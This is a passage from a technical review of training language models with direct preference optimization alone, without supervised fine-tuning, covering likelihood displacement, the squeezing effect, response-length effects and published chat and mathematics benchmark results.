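Displacement occurred in every setting, but skipping SFT did not consistently make it worse. The chosen response's probability fell less on the base model in four of the six rows. Razin and colleagues call displacement catastrophic when probability moves to responses that are much worse than the chosen one, often ones with the opposite meaning. Among the base models, they list such responses only for Gemma-2B, where training to prefer "No" over "Never" raised the probability of "Yes". After SFT, they found some for all three models.

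On the base models, the chosen token's probability began close to zero and rose sharply within a few steps before these falls reversed some or all of the gain. By step 100, its average gain since the start was between 0.46 and 0.99 in five of the six settings. The exception was Llama-3-8B trained on Yes over No, where Yes kept a gain of about 0.12 in most runs. In the worst-looking case, Llama-3-8B had moved nearly all the probability from "Sure" to "certain" by step 25, but "Sure" was back near 0.99 by step 100. The paper's formal definition of displacement compares the chosen responses' log probabilities before and after training, and most of these base-model runs would not meet it. DPO can therefore make a rare answer common on a base model when the answer is one token long, and the model doesn't have to learn a format or stop at the right place.

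For longer responses, Razin and colleagues trace displacement to similarity between the chosen and rejected responses, as the model represents them. At each position the network computes a hidden embedding, the vector from which it predicts the next token. Let $H_w$ be the sum of these vectors along the chosen response and $H_l$ the sum along the rejected one. Their centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score is

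$$\text{CHES}=H_w\cdot H_l-\|H_w\|^2$$

This has the same form as the condition on $g_w$ and $g_l$ above, with the sign reversed and hidden embeddings in place of gradients. A high score therefore predicts that the chosen response will lose probability. The full theory weights each pair of positions by a coefficient. For the score, Razin and colleagues set every coefficient to 1, because on average over 69% of them were positive in the models and datasets they examined.

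The simplified score still predicted the results well. The researchers ranked pairs from UltraFeedback by CHES score, took sets of 512 pairs at five points in the ranking, and trained OLMo-1B, Gemma-2B and Llama-3-8B on each set. The higher the score, the more the chosen responses' log probability fell, though it rose on the lowest-scoring pairs. Similarity in wording, measured by edit distance, did not predict displacement. The paper lists the base versions of these models and describes no SFT stage for these runs, so the runs appear to apply DPO directly to base models, using ordinary chat data. If so, the choice of training pairs strongly affects whether a base model becomes more or less likely to produce the chosen responses.

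These results count against a more sweeping claim, which *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) summarises, that DPO inevitably lowers the likelihood of chosen responses. The argument rests on the fact that a KL divergence is never negative. For responses drawn from the reference model,

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]=-\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta)\le 0$$

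If the chosen responses resemble samples from the reference, as they may after SFT on those same responses, their average implicit reward can't rise above zero. But chosen responses written by chat models are not typical samples from a base model, so the identity doesn't limit their average reward, and their probability may go up or down.

Razin and colleagues' best-known result comes from instruction-tuned models. They sampled pairs of responses to unsafe prompts from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, marked refusals as better, and trained the model on them. Its refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. For more than 70% of the prompts, both responses were refusals. When the researchers instead used pairs in which one response refused and the other complied, the chosen responses became more likely and the refusal rate did not drop. Training a base model on pairs of competent answers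 could similarly make it less likely to answer, because each pair compares one answer with another.

### Where the lost probability goes

Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, explain where the missing probability goes. A language model computes a score for each token and converts the scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which exponentiates them and rescales the results to sum to 1. A gradient step against one token lowers its score and raises the score of each other token in proportion to that other token's current probability. The most likely of these other tokens therefore gets the largest increase, and the rest can lose probability even though the update did not target them. Ren and Sutherland call this the squeezing effect.

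Suppose three tokens have probabilities of 90%, 9% and 1%, and the 1% token is the rejected one. A gradient step of size 1 on the logits to make that token less likely changes the probabilities to 95.6%, 4.3% and 0.16%. The rejected token loses less than one percentage point, but the leading token gains more than five, most of it from the middle token. If the middle token belongs to the chosen response, the part of the DPO update that favours that response has to offset this loss.

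Ren and Sutherland tested the effect on Pythia models from 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters and on two small Qwen1.5 models. They trained each with SFT and then DPO, on 5,000 examples from Anthropic's dialogue data or UltraFeedback. During DPO, the probability fell for the chosen and rejected responses, paraphrases of both and the several other kinds of text they tracked. To find what had become more probable, they took the model's most probable token at each position in the chosen response. The log probability of this sequence rose from −113 to −63 within eight epochs, faster than SFT had raised that of the chosen responses. Each token was predicted from the preceding text of the chosen response, so the increase shows that the model became more confident in its top predictions but doesn't show what it would write on its own. Ren and Sutherland suggest that such confidence could lead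 to repeated phrases.

All of these models had been through SFT, and the findings suggest two opposing effects for a base model. Squeezing is stronger when the rejected response is unlikely, and answers written by chat models are probably less likely under a base model than under an SFT model. Probability would shift to the tokens already most likely under the base model, which may belong to a forum thread or a list of questions. But squeezing is also stronger when the distribution is already concentrated on a few tokens, and Ren and Sutherland found that longer SFT before DPO made the fall in probability worse. Skipping SFT avoids this additional fall. The mixed results in Razin and colleagues' single-token experiments are consistent with both effects.

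Ren and Sutherland also trained a model with SFT on both the chosen and the rejected responses before DPO, so that the rejected ones would no longer be unlikely. With ChatGPT as the judge, this model's win rate against a model trained with SFT on the chosen responses alone rose from 47% before DPO to 69% after four epochs of it. With Claude as the judge, it rose from 47% to 60%. SFT may therefore help partly by making both kinds of response likely enough for DPO to work on, which DPO-only training doesn't do beforehand.

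Later work attributes squeezing to DPO's updates against rejected responses, which SFT on chosen responses doesn't make. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), a study of vision-language models, finds that squeezing arises when the rejected response is an easy negative, one the model already separates from the chosen response. The loss on such a pair is small, but DPO's weighting often fails to suppress the rejected response's gradient enough. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) attributes squeezing to the way these updates amplify errors along directions where the loss curves steeply, and proposes a training method that favours flatter regions. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) extends the analysis to reinforcement learning and derives a score for identifying harmful tokens before an update.

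Feng, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Analyzing and Understanding the Limitations of DPO*, offer a different explanation of why DPO depends on good SFT. They treat $\rho(y_w)$ and $\rho(y_l)$, the ratios of trained to reference probability for the chosen and rejected responses, as the variables that training adjusts. The loss is $\rho(y_l)/\rho(y_w)$ times as sensitive to the chosen response's ratio as to the rejected one's, so it is less sensitive to the chosen response's ratio once the margin is positive. They conclude that DPO lowers the probability of rejected responses faster than it raises that of chosen ones, and that a model with poor SFT starts in a region where the chosen response is slow to improve.

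The paper is purely theoretical, and its argument about SFT is weak. Any model that serves as its own reference starts with both ratios at 1, so a base model and an SFT model start from the same point. Feng and colleagues get different starting points because they plot the loss with both reference probabilities set to 1, which effectively removes the reference. The asymmetry also depends on the choice of variables, since the two derivatives are equal and opposite when taken with respect to log probabilities. DPO may well be sensitive to the quality of SFT, as experiments the paper cites suggest, but this analysis doesn't explain why.

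### How response length enters the reward

The implicit reward adds up changes over all the tokens in a response:

$$\hat r(x,y)=\beta\sum_t\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,\,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t\mid x,\,y_{<t})}$$

The same small change in each token's log probability has a larger effect on the reward of a longer response. Suppose beta is 0.1 and training raises the log probability of each token in any answer-like text by 0.05. A 100-token response gains a reward of 0.5, and a 400-token response gains 2. If the longer response is the chosen one, the margin is 1.5, although the model has learned nothing about which answer is better. If the longer response is the rejected one, lowering each token's log probability by 0.05 gives the same margin.

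When the lengths differ, features that both responses share may therefore not cancel. This can push DPO to make answer-like text more likely in general if chosen responses are longer, and less likely if rejected responses are longer. Razin and colleagues' data fit this pattern. The rejected response was often longer in pairs with high CHES scores, on which the chosen responses lost probability, while the chosen response tended to be longer in pairs with low scores. The researchers attribute this link between score and length to the fact that hidden embeddings from different responses nearly always have positive inner products (more than 99% of them for Llama-3-8B on UltraFeedback).

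Earlier work cited by Chen and colleagues found that chosen responses are usually longer. Public preference data could therefore push a base model towards answering as a side effect, and also teach it to write at length. A base reference leaves more room for these changes. In the invented example, the chosen response's tokens had a typical probability of 5% under the base reference and 30% under the SFT reference, so their average log probability could rise by at most 3.0 from the base reference and 1.2 from the SFT reference.

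The end-of-turn token, in contrast, appears only once in a response. Raising its probability from 0.1% to 90% adds 6.8 to the log probability, or 0.68 to the reward at a beta of 0.1, and most of that cancels if the rejected response also ends with the token. Even if it didn't cancel, a uniform rise of 0.05 in log probability per token would add more than twice as much to the margin when the chosen response is 300 tokens longer. A base model can therefore reach a large margin while still generating text past the end of its answer.

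## What happens when a chat assistant is trained with DPO alone?

In published chat experiments, models trained with DPO alone score well below models that went through SFT. They can give a sensible answer but tend to keep writing after it, adding stray template tokens or an invented conversation. The same models can do well on multiple-choice tests, which don't require them to end a reply.

### Scores on chat benchmarks

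Tunstall and colleagues trained Mistral 7B, a base model from 2023, in four ways to find out which stages of Zephyr's training mattered. The DPO runs trained on UltraFeedback for one epoch (one pass through the data) with beta at 0.1. The SFT runs began with one epoch on about 200,000 multi-turn dialogues that GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote for UltraChat.

The models were scored on two benchmarks. MT-Bench has 160 questions in two-turn conversations, and GPT-4 rates each reply from 1 to 10. AlpacaEval has 805 single-turn questions, and its score is how often GPT-4 prefers the model's reply to one from text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model.

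| Training | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval win rate |
|---|---|---|
| DPO only | 4.76 | 30.76% |
| SFT only | 6.64 | 85.65% |
| SFT, then more SFT on UltraFeedback's chosen responses | 6.19 | 78.54% |
| SFT, then DPO | 7.00 | 86.07% |

SFT accounts for most of the difference between these runs. Adding DPO after SFT raised the MT-Bench score by 0.36 and the AlpacaEval win rate by 0.42 percentage points, which is well within AlpacaEval's standard error of about 1.2 points. A longer DPO stage helped more, and the released Zephyr, which had three epochs of DPO after SFT, reached 7.34 on MT-Bench and 90.60% on AlpacaEval. The DPO-only model had just one epoch of DPO.

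More SFT on UltraFeedback's chosen responses lowered both scores, so DPO's gain on MT-Bench didn't come simply from training on good answers. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports a similar result for a more recent family of open models. SFT on the chosen responses from its preference data made an SFT model worse on every evaluation task, while DPO on the same data improved it. Once a model can answer, comparing two responses can evidently teach it something that copying the better one doesn't.

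Tunstall and colleagues conclude that without SFT, models are "not able to learn at all from feedback". Their results can't support a claim that strong because they don't include an MT-Bench score for Mistral 7B before any fine-tuning. DPO improved the model considerably if it would have scored 3 before training, but made it slightly worse if it would have scored 5.

The DPO-only model was also better than "at all" suggests. It beat text-davinci-003 on nearly a third of the AlpacaEval questions. Its MT-Bench score of 4.76 was higher than the 2.75 listed for StableLM-Tuned-α, a 7-billion-parameter chat model trained with SFT, and not far below the 5.17 of the much larger Falcon-Instruct 40B. Those models started from different base models, so the comparison is weak evidence about SFT itself, but it does show that the DPO-only model scored within the range of chat models of the time.

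### Replies that do not stop

The Zephyr paper's appendix includes one of the DPO-only model's MT-Bench conversations. The user asked what position you are in if you have just overtaken the second person in a race, and where the person you overtook is. The model correctly replied that you are now second and the other person is third, matching word for word the reply of the model trained with both SFT and DPO. The DPO-only model then wrote the markers that open a system message, a user's turn and an assistant's turn, with nothing between them, and repeated that sequence until the sample breaks off.

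The follow-up question changed "second person" to "last person". It has no sensible answer, since nobody can be behind the last runner to overtake them. The DPO-only model said you would now be last and the person you overtook second to last, which puts the two runners in the wrong order. The model trained with SFT and DPO also accepted the premise, but it placed you ahead of the person you had passed. The DPO-only model again followed its reply with template markers.

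Tunstall and colleagues say this sample shows the model struggling to learn the chat template. That is a much narrower problem than being unable to learn from feedback. If a program had cut off the first reply at the first marker, a user couldn't have told the two models apart.

The sample doesn't show that DPO taught the model to answer, either, because untouched Mistral 7B might have given the same short reply. We could distinguish these possibilities by measuring the base model's score with the same template and the DPO-only model's score with everything after the first marker removed.

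A model that still continues documents would be expected to repeat the markers, because its prompt contained them in that order and repeating them extends the pattern. DPO does little to correct this, since the training signal about endings mostly cancels within a pair. The repeated markers may also have lowered the model's scores on more than one reply. GPT-4 probably rated the first reply with the markers included, and that reply probably remained in the conversation when the model answered the follow-up question.

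In *KTO*, Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024) found the same kind of failure on other models and data. They trained four Pythia base models (1.4 to 12 billion parameters) and three Llama base models (7, 13 and 30 billion) on a mixture of three preference datasets: Anthropic's dialogue data, OpenAssistant and SHP. GPT-4 then compared each model's replies with the responses SFT would have used as targets, judging helpfulness, harmlessness and conciseness.

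In "KTO: Model Alignment as Prospect Theoretic Optimization", models trained with DPO alone, without supervised fine-tuning first, tended to ramble and make up entire conversations. The paper also tested its own method, KTO, which learns from single responses labelled desirable or undesirable instead of pairs. Without supervised fine-tuning, DPO made replies much longer, while KTO kept their average length roughly the same.

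KTO alone had a higher win rate than DPO alone on all three Llama models. The gap was significant at 7 and 30 billion parameters (p < 0.01 after correction for multiple comparisons). The two methods did not differ significantly on the Pythia models, and Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest that a model needs a certain capacity before the choice of method matters. KTO alone also matched SFT followed by DPO on the Llama models.

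Part of this gap probably reflects length. The judge was instructed to value conciseness, so a good answer followed by three invented exchanges would lose marks for them. A win rate doesn't distinguish that reply from one that was poor from the start. The difference matters to users because extra text is easier to remove than a bad answer is to improve.

A model trained with SFT may still fail to end its turn after DPO. Ethayarajh and colleagues print replies from several versions of Llama-30B to a user who wants shows similar to *Breaking Bad*. The SFT-only model said that there are a lot of shows with those elements and stopped, which didn't help the user. After SFT and DPO, the model made some recommendations, then wrote and answered four more messages in the user's voice until the researchers truncated the text. This is a single example, but it suggests that DPO can undo some of what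 SFT taught about ending a turn.

### High scores on multiple-choice tests

Saeidi, Verma and Baral (2024), in *Insights into Alignment*, also trained Mistral 7B on UltraFeedback for one epoch with beta at 0.1. They compared DPO with KTO, IPO and CPO. IPO replaces DPO's logistic loss with a squared one, and CPO drops the reference model and adds an SFT term for the chosen response. They ran all four methods on the base model and on a version trained with SFT on UltraChat.

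On MT-Bench, DPO and IPO without SFT scored below SFT alone, while KTO and CPO without SFT scored about the same as SFT alone. This agrees with the earlier chat results. But on most other benchmarks, DPO did better without SFT than with it.

| Benchmark | SFT only | SFT, then DPO | DPO only |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (academic and professional knowledge) | 60.92 | 59.88 | 63.14 |
| Average of seven reasoning tests | 66.1 | 68.3 | 70.6 |
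| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 43.73 | 44.78 | 51.20 |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 43.2 | 46.0 | 49.4 |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a passage) | 85.16 | 85.29 | 86.78 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 26.76 | 30.62 | 36.01 |

For SFT followed by DPO, the reasoning average here differs from the paper's. The paper gives 65.64, but the seven scores in that row average 68.3. The paper gives the same number, 65.64, as this model's average in another table, so it is probably a copying error.

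A model that can't stop generating text can still do well on these tests because most of them don't require it to write anything. For MMLU, the evaluation program shows the model five solved questions, then a new question with four options. It typically compares the probabilities the model gives to A, B, C and D as the next token and takes the most likely letter as the model's answer.

Suppose a model gives the letters A, B, C and D probabilities of 0.5%, 2%, 0.3% and 0.2%, and B is correct. The program marks the question as right, although the model would write something other than one of these letters 97% of the time. The score also doesn't depend on what the model would write after the B.

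Other tests compare whole options instead of letters. For an option $a$ with length $|a|$, the program computes

$$s(a)=\frac{\log\pi_\theta(a\mid x)}{|a|}$$

and picks the option with the highest score. Saeidi and colleagues used a length-normalised measure of this kind for several of their benchmarks, including HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of a short scene. This is close to what a base model learned in pretraining, and the program never waits for an end-of-turn token. On most of these tests, solved examples in the prompt also show the model what format to use, so it doesn't need to understand a chat template.

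GSM8K does require the model to write out a solution. But here, too, the prompt contains five worked problems, and evaluation programs usually extract the final number and discard whatever follows. A model that solves the problem and then invents another one can receive full marks. On MT-Bench, GPT-4 would rate the extra text as part of the reply.

The MMLU result is also weak evidence that DPO added knowledge. Saeidi and colleagues give no scores for untouched Mistral 7B, but all four preference methods scored between 62.3 and 63.1 without SFT and between 59.1 and 59.9 with it, so the choice of method hardly affected the score. The simplest explanation is that the base model already scored around 63 and SFT on chat dialogues lowered that by two or three points. In that case, DPO preserved the model's knowledge but didn't add to it.

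GSM8K was less uniform. Without SFT, the scores ranged from 19.86 for IPO to 42.15 for KTO, so the loss clearly mattered there.

Saeidi and colleagues also applied the four methods to Mistral-7B-Instruct, an instruction-tuned model, with no further SFT. DPO scored 7.51 on MT-Bench, about the same as the 7.47 from more SFT on the same model. IPO, which had done poorly when trained from the base model, scored highest, at 7.60. DPO can therefore work without an SFT stage of its own if the starting model can already answer and then stop. The Instruct model is from a later Mistral version than the base model in the other runs, so scores from the two set-ups aren't directly comparable.

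### Extra dialogues and small learning rates

The models with SFT had trained on far more data. In Tunstall and colleagues' ablation, the model with both stages trained on 200,000 UltraChat dialogues before DPO, while the DPO-only model trained on none of them. These dialogues had several turns, whereas UltraFeedback pairs compare responses to a single prompt. Half of the MT-Bench score comes from a second turn, so the extra data was especially relevant to that benchmark.

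A model trained on all 1.47 million of the original UltraChat dialogues got capital letters wrong and opened answers with phrases like "I don't have personal experiences", even when the question was how to clean a car. Tunstall and colleagues therefore corrected the capitalisation and filtered out unhelpful responses. As a result, the model learned from SFT not only how to answer, but also what the researchers had decided a good answer looks like. Saeidi and colleagues also used an SFT model trained on UltraChat, so their comparison has the same problem.

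A fairer experiment would use only UltraFeedback's chosen responses for SFT and then run DPO on the pairs. Ethayarajh and colleagues came closer to this, since their SFT targets were a subset of the chosen responses in the preference data. DPO alone still led to rambling and invented conversations. A lack of extra dialogues therefore can't fully explain the failure to stop, though it may explain much of the score gap in the Mistral experiments.

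The learning rate, which sets the size of each training update, probably also limits DPO alone. Tunstall and colleagues used a peak rate of 0.00002 for SFT and 0.0000005 for DPO, one-fortieth as large. The small rate makes sense after SFT, when the model already answers and only needs adjusting. A base model has to change more, and the same rate may leave it largely unchanged.

Too few updates could have the same effect, but Saeidi and colleagues' results make that less likely to be the full explanation. In the Zephyr ablation, an epoch of about 64,000 pairs in batches of 32 gives around 2,000 updates. Saeidi and colleagues used the same peak learning rate with batches of 8, which gives nearly 7,900 updates, and their DPO-only model still scored below SFT alone on MT-Bench.

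Later experiments with KTO suggest that a larger rate can work on a base model. Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend a rate of 0.000005 for KTO, ten times the usual one for DPO, whether or not SFT comes first. At that rate, they trained Llama-3 8B on UltraFeedback with and without SFT:

| Llama-3 8B | AlpacaEval, adjusted for length | BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning) | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, then KTO | 10.59 | 65.15 | 60.20 |
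| KTO only | 11.25 | 65.26 | 57.92 |

Skipping SFT made little difference to chat or reasoning but lowered mathematics scores by about two points. The two runs used different values of beta (0.05 with SFT and 0.10 without), each suited to its starting point. The DPO-only models in the earlier comparisons instead used settings that researchers had established for DPO after SFT.

DPO may not do as well as KTO at the higher learning rate. Ethayarajh and colleagues warn that too large a rate lowers the implicit rewards of desirable and undesirable responses alike. With DPO, this would be likelihood displacement, and much of it would harm a base model that already gives chat answers a low probability. A fair test would run DPO on the base model at several learning rates and report reply length along with the scores.

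### Small models and newer base models

*Improving LLM Safety and Helpfulness using SFT and DPO* (Pant, 2025) included the base model without further training, which the larger studies left out. The study used OPT-350M, Meta's 350-million-parameter model, and Anthropic's dialogue data. A separate reward model scored each version's replies to 50 ordinary prompts and 50 prompts that contained the word "kill", "murder" or "rape". Replies above a threshold score counted as helpful or harmless.

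| OPT-350M | Helpful replies | Harmless replies | Average reward, ordinary prompts | Average reward, harmful prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 22% | 42% | −2.89 | −3.60 |
| DPO only | 46% | 36% | −2.35 | −3.58 |
| SFT only | 56% | 48% | −1.32 | −3.52 |
| SFT, then DPO | 66% | 44% | −1.15 | −3.68 |

DPO alone raised the number of helpful replies from 11 of the 50 to 23. An increase that large is unlikely to be chance, and it is evidence against the claim that a base model learns nothing from preference pairs. SFT alone produced 28 helpful replies, which is too close to 23 to rank the two methods on this measure, though SFT's lead in average reward is clearer.

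The harmlessness results are weak evidence for ranking the four models, because each had between 18 and 24 harmless replies out of 50 and their average rewards were nearly equal. DPO alone had fewer harmless replies than the base model but a marginally higher average reward, so the ordering depends on where Pant set the threshold. SFT alone did better on harmlessness than SFT followed by DPO, although the paper's abstract describes the combination as best on every metric.

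The design also hides the main fault of DPO-only models, which is that they go on to invent a conversation. Pant limited every reply to 50 tokens, or two or three sentences, which left little room for this. The study therefore mostly measures how replies begin, and the race question in the Zephyr paper suggests that a DPO-only model can begin well. The base model also sometimes produced empty or incomplete replies, which the reward model scored very low, so some of the gain may have come simply from training the model to write full sentences.

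Other choices worked against DPO. To fit the available hardware, Pant trained the DPO model for one epoch with LoRA, which trains small added matrices instead of all the weights. Pant trained the SFT model for two epochs. *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models* (Feng and Yang, 2026) found that training all the weights consistently beat LoRA on a model the size of GPT-2, so LoRA may have hurt the DPO model's results.

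Feng and Yang also ran DPO without SFT on two tasks outside chat: deciding whether two sentences are paraphrases, and continuing Shakespearean sonnets. DPO alone could match the accuracy of a good SFT model when the preference pairs closely paralleled the supervised task. This makes sense for a yes-or-no judgement, because a pair that ranks the right verdict above the wrong one contains the same information as a label, and the model doesn't need to learn when to stop. Razin and colleagues' single-token experiments, in which DPO on a base model often made a rare answer common, are consistent with this.

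DPO alone has worked less well on longer tasks with a fixed format. *DiaTool-DPO* (2025) adapts DPO to conversations where a model must call software tools, ask the user for missing details, or turn down requests that no tool can handle. It used two proprietary models, with 8 billion and 3.1 billion parameters, trained from scratch with Korean, because open models couldn't handle Korean well enough without SFT. Without SFT, the larger model did markedly worse on everything except asking for missing details, and the smaller model did poorly on every measure.

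Training can still fail on a more recent base model. *PEARL* (2026) used reinforcement learning, not DPO, to train models to translate optimisation problems from words into a form a solver can process. On Qwen3-8B-Base without SFT, the reward began to fall after 60 steps, which the paper attributes to the model not keeping to the required output format. Qwen3-4B-Instruct, which is smaller but already instruction-tuned, reached similar final performance with and without additional SFT.

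## Why does mathematics improve so little without supervised examples?

On school mathematics, DPO makes a base model write longer answers without reliably teaching it to set out a solution and finish with a number. *Balancing the Budget* (Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter, 2025) found that 10,000 preference pairs improved an 8-billion-parameter base model only modestly, and that using a tenth of the same budget for SFT before DPO made a large difference. Raghavendra and colleagues call this the cold-start problem. They attribute it to a reference model that often answers without any steps, and to DPO's penalty for moving away from that reference. Their results show that the base model does answer this way, but provide much less evidence that the penalty limits its improvement.

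### How the experiment divided its budget

Raghavendra and colleagues studied how best to split a fixed number of annotated examples between SFT and preference pairs. They ran more than 1,000 training runs with totals from 100 to 20,000 examples. They used 100%, 75%, 50%, 25% or 0% of each total for SFT and the rest for DPO, so 0% means training with DPO alone. The models were Llama 3 base models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters and Qwen2.5 base models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion.

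The chat experiments had used general dialogue data. Here, each run trained and tested a model on a single task.

| Task | SFT examples | Preference pairs | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarisation | Reddit posts with summaries | Human comparisons of Reddit summaries | How often GPT-4o prefers the model's summary to a reference summary |
| Helpfulness | Highest-rated responses from HelpSteer and HelpSteer2 | Highest-rated against lowest-rated responses from the same datasets | How often GPT-4o prefers the model's reply to a reference reply |
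| Instruction following | Tülu 3 instructions with responses | Tülu 3 pairs | Accuracy on IFEval, whose instructions a program can check |
| School mathematics | GSM8K questions with solutions by GPT-4o | Tülu 3 questions with solutions by a fine-tuned Llama model | Accuracy on GSM8K's test questions |

With fewer than 1,000 examples, SFT alone gave the best results. With larger budgets, mixtures with more preference pairs did better. On summarisation, helpfulness and mathematics, 5,000 examples with a 25% SFT share did about as well as 20,000 with a 75% share. So preference pairs helped models that had already had some SFT, but they helped less in mathematics, where even the best mixture was only modestly better than SFT alone.

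### DPO alone at different model sizes

SFT on the base model steadily improved results as the data grew, at 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. DPO alone did little or nothing for the smaller models on any task. With more parameters and enough preference pairs, it improved summarisation and instruction following, but improved mathematics only modestly. Raghavendra and colleagues report a cold-start problem on all four tasks, including helpfulness, so mathematics differs from the others only in degree.

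Summarisation and instruction following have been described as stylistic tasks. The scoring may also contribute. A judge can prefer a slightly clearer summary, so a small change in the model can register as a gain. GSM8K gives credit only for the correct final number, so a model that has learned to write four plausible steps but then makes an error gets the same mark as one that guesses wrong.

The result differs from that of Saeidi and colleagues, whose Mistral experiments found that DPO alone beat SFT alone on GSM8K. Their SFT data consisted of chat dialogues, which teach little mathematics, and their test prompts included five worked problems for the model to imitate. Raghavendra and colleagues used mathematical solutions for SFT and gave no worked problems at test time, only a system message describing the required format, inside a chat template that a base model has not learned to use.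 DPO-only training can therefore look much worse on the same benchmark when the prompt doesn't show the model how to answer.

### How few supervised examples were enough

To find out how much SFT the model needed, the researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B on 10,000 examples, of which 1,000 (10%), 100 (1%) or none were SFT examples and the rest were preference pairs. They did this for mathematics and instruction following, using both DPO and KTO.

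A small amount of SFT improved mathematics sharply and instruction following more gradually. The pattern was similar for KTO, so the problem isn't specific to DPO. According to the paper's abstract, an SFT share below 10% improves performance on benchmarks such as GSM8K by "15-20%".

The text doesn't specify whether that figure is in percentage points or a relative increase. If DPO alone solved 40% of the problems, a gain of 15 to 20 percentage points would raise the score to between 55% and 60%, but a relative gain of 15% to 20% would raise it only to between 46% and 48%. The phrase "below 10%" is also based on a single share, the 1% run with 100 SFT examples. The researchers used exactly 10% when they examined the model's answers more closely, and they conclude more cautiously that a share as low as 10% "can sometimes provide substantial benefits".

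Making a tenth of the dataset SFT examples adds little cost when a model writes them. The researchers paid $0.0023 for each SFT example from GPT-4o and $0.0011 for each preference judgement. At those prices, 10,000 preference pairs cost $11.00, and replacing 1,000 of them with SFT examples raises the total to $12.20. The researchers also simulated other price ratios, from an SFT example costing ten times as much as a pair to one costing a fifth as much. Under most of these ratios, they recommend some initial SFT and then spending most of the budget on preference data.

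### What the answers looked like

Raghavendra and colleagues also read answers to 50 random GSM8K test questions and recorded whether the final answer was correct, whether the response contained any multistep reasoning, and whether it followed the exact format. The format was numbered lines beginning "Step 1:", "Step 2:" and so on, then a last line with four hash signs and the number. They did not check whether the reasoning was correct. With 50 answers, a share near one half has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points, so the sample can reveal only large differences.

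The base model often replied with a word or a phrase, although the system message asked for steps. DPO alone produced some multistep reasoning, but it didn't teach the exact format or meaningfully improve accuracy. SFT on 10% of the data, followed by DPO, fixed the format and raised accuracy.

In one problem from the paper, a pair of boots costs five dollars more than two pairs of heels together. One pair of heels costs $33 and the other twice as much, so the boots cost $104. The untouched base model answered $200. After 1,000 SFT examples, the model wrote four steps in the right format but subtracted the five dollars instead of adding it, and answered 94. The model also trained on 9,000 preference pairs answered 104.

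The DPO-only model wrote a numbered list that began by calling the price of the more expensive heels $x$. Lines four through eight repeated the same meaningless sentence about a total of "38 + 0", and the model never gave an answer. This is one example, but the average lengths suggest it was not unusual.

| Llama 3 8B | Average answer length in characters |
|---|---|
| Base model | 289 |
| 1,000 SFT examples | 426 |
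| 1,000 SFT examples, then 9,000 pairs | 446 |
| 10,000 pairs, no SFT | 568 |
| Training data | 457 |

DPO alone nearly doubled the length of the base model's answers and made them about a quarter longer than the training data. A few very long answers could raise an average over 50 questions, but the paper also describes the extra text as rambling. The answer about the boots fits Ren and Sutherland's earlier suggestion that DPO's squeezing effect could produce repeated phrases.

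Raghavendra and colleagues conclude that a little SFT aligns the model's response style with the preference data. The resulting model is then a compatible reference, and DPO can improve it without moving far from it. In a blog post, *Disentangling Post training performance from data*, the first author argues that a preference pair carries a weaker signal than a worked example, so preference pairs are better used to make the reasoning accurate than to establish the style.

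### Is the pull towards the reference to blame?

If the reference model were limiting improvement, lowering beta should help, because a lower beta lets the trained model move further from the reference. The researchers tried values below their usual 0.1 in DPO-only training on mathematics, with 1,000 and 10,000 pairs, and accuracy rose slightly. They read this as support for their explanation, but the small gain counts against the reference being the main cause. A modest amount of SFT raised accuracy far more than lowering beta did.

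DPO's use of the reference also makes a strong pull less plausible, because the reference only determines how soon a pair loses its influence. A lower beta keeps each pair influential for longer, but it does not separately train the model to make either solution likely.

The answer lengths also suggest that the DPO-only model was not held too close to the base model. If it had been, it should still have given many short answers, but its answers were longer on average than those in the training data. Its style had changed a lot from the base model's but still wasn't the required one. In theory, too, a beta of 0.1 can allow rare responses to become common, as the earlier example of the optimal policy showed.

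The preference pairs better explain the missing format. Raghavendra and colleagues wanted responses with some mathematical ability, so they sampled the solutions from a Llama 3.1 8B checkpoint already trained on 1,000 SFT examples, rather than from the base model. That checkpoint had learned the format, so both solutions in a pair probably followed it most of the time. Most of the format, including an opening "Step 1:", would then cancel in the DPO gradient. The DPO-only answer about the boots numbered its lines "1:", "2:" and so on, without the word "Step".

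KTO doesn't pair responses, but it raises the probability of desirable ones and lowers the probability of undesirable ones. If both groups share a format, the opposing effects on that format would largely cancel too, which may be why KTO had the same difficulty.

The scoring further weakened the signal about format. GPT-4o rated each solution from 1 to 5. A correct solution in the exact format received 5, a correct one with a formatting flaw received 4, and a well-formatted one with an error received 3. Pairing a 4 with a 3 would therefore train the model to prefer the worse layout. This ranking is sensible for a model that already knows the format, since correctness matters more than layout, but it teaches the format poorly to a base model.

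The origin of the pairs also makes the SFT result harder to interpret. Training Llama 3.1 8B on 1,000 SFT examples before DPO brought it close to the model that had written the solutions. DPO then had a reference that matched its data, as Rafailov and colleagues recommend, while the DPO-only run did not. The experiment can't show whether 1,000 examples are enough in general or worked so well here because they recreated the source of the pairs. Sampling pairs from the base model instead would test this by giving the DPO-only run a matching reference.

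SFT had two further advantages in mathematics. Its questions came from the training set of GSM8K, the benchmark used for testing, whereas the preference pairs used Tülu 3 questions. Its solutions came from GPT-4o, and the researchers kept only those with the correct final answer, while the chosen solutions in the pairs came from a much weaker model. Some of the gap between SFT and DPO alone may reflect better examples on more relevant questions.

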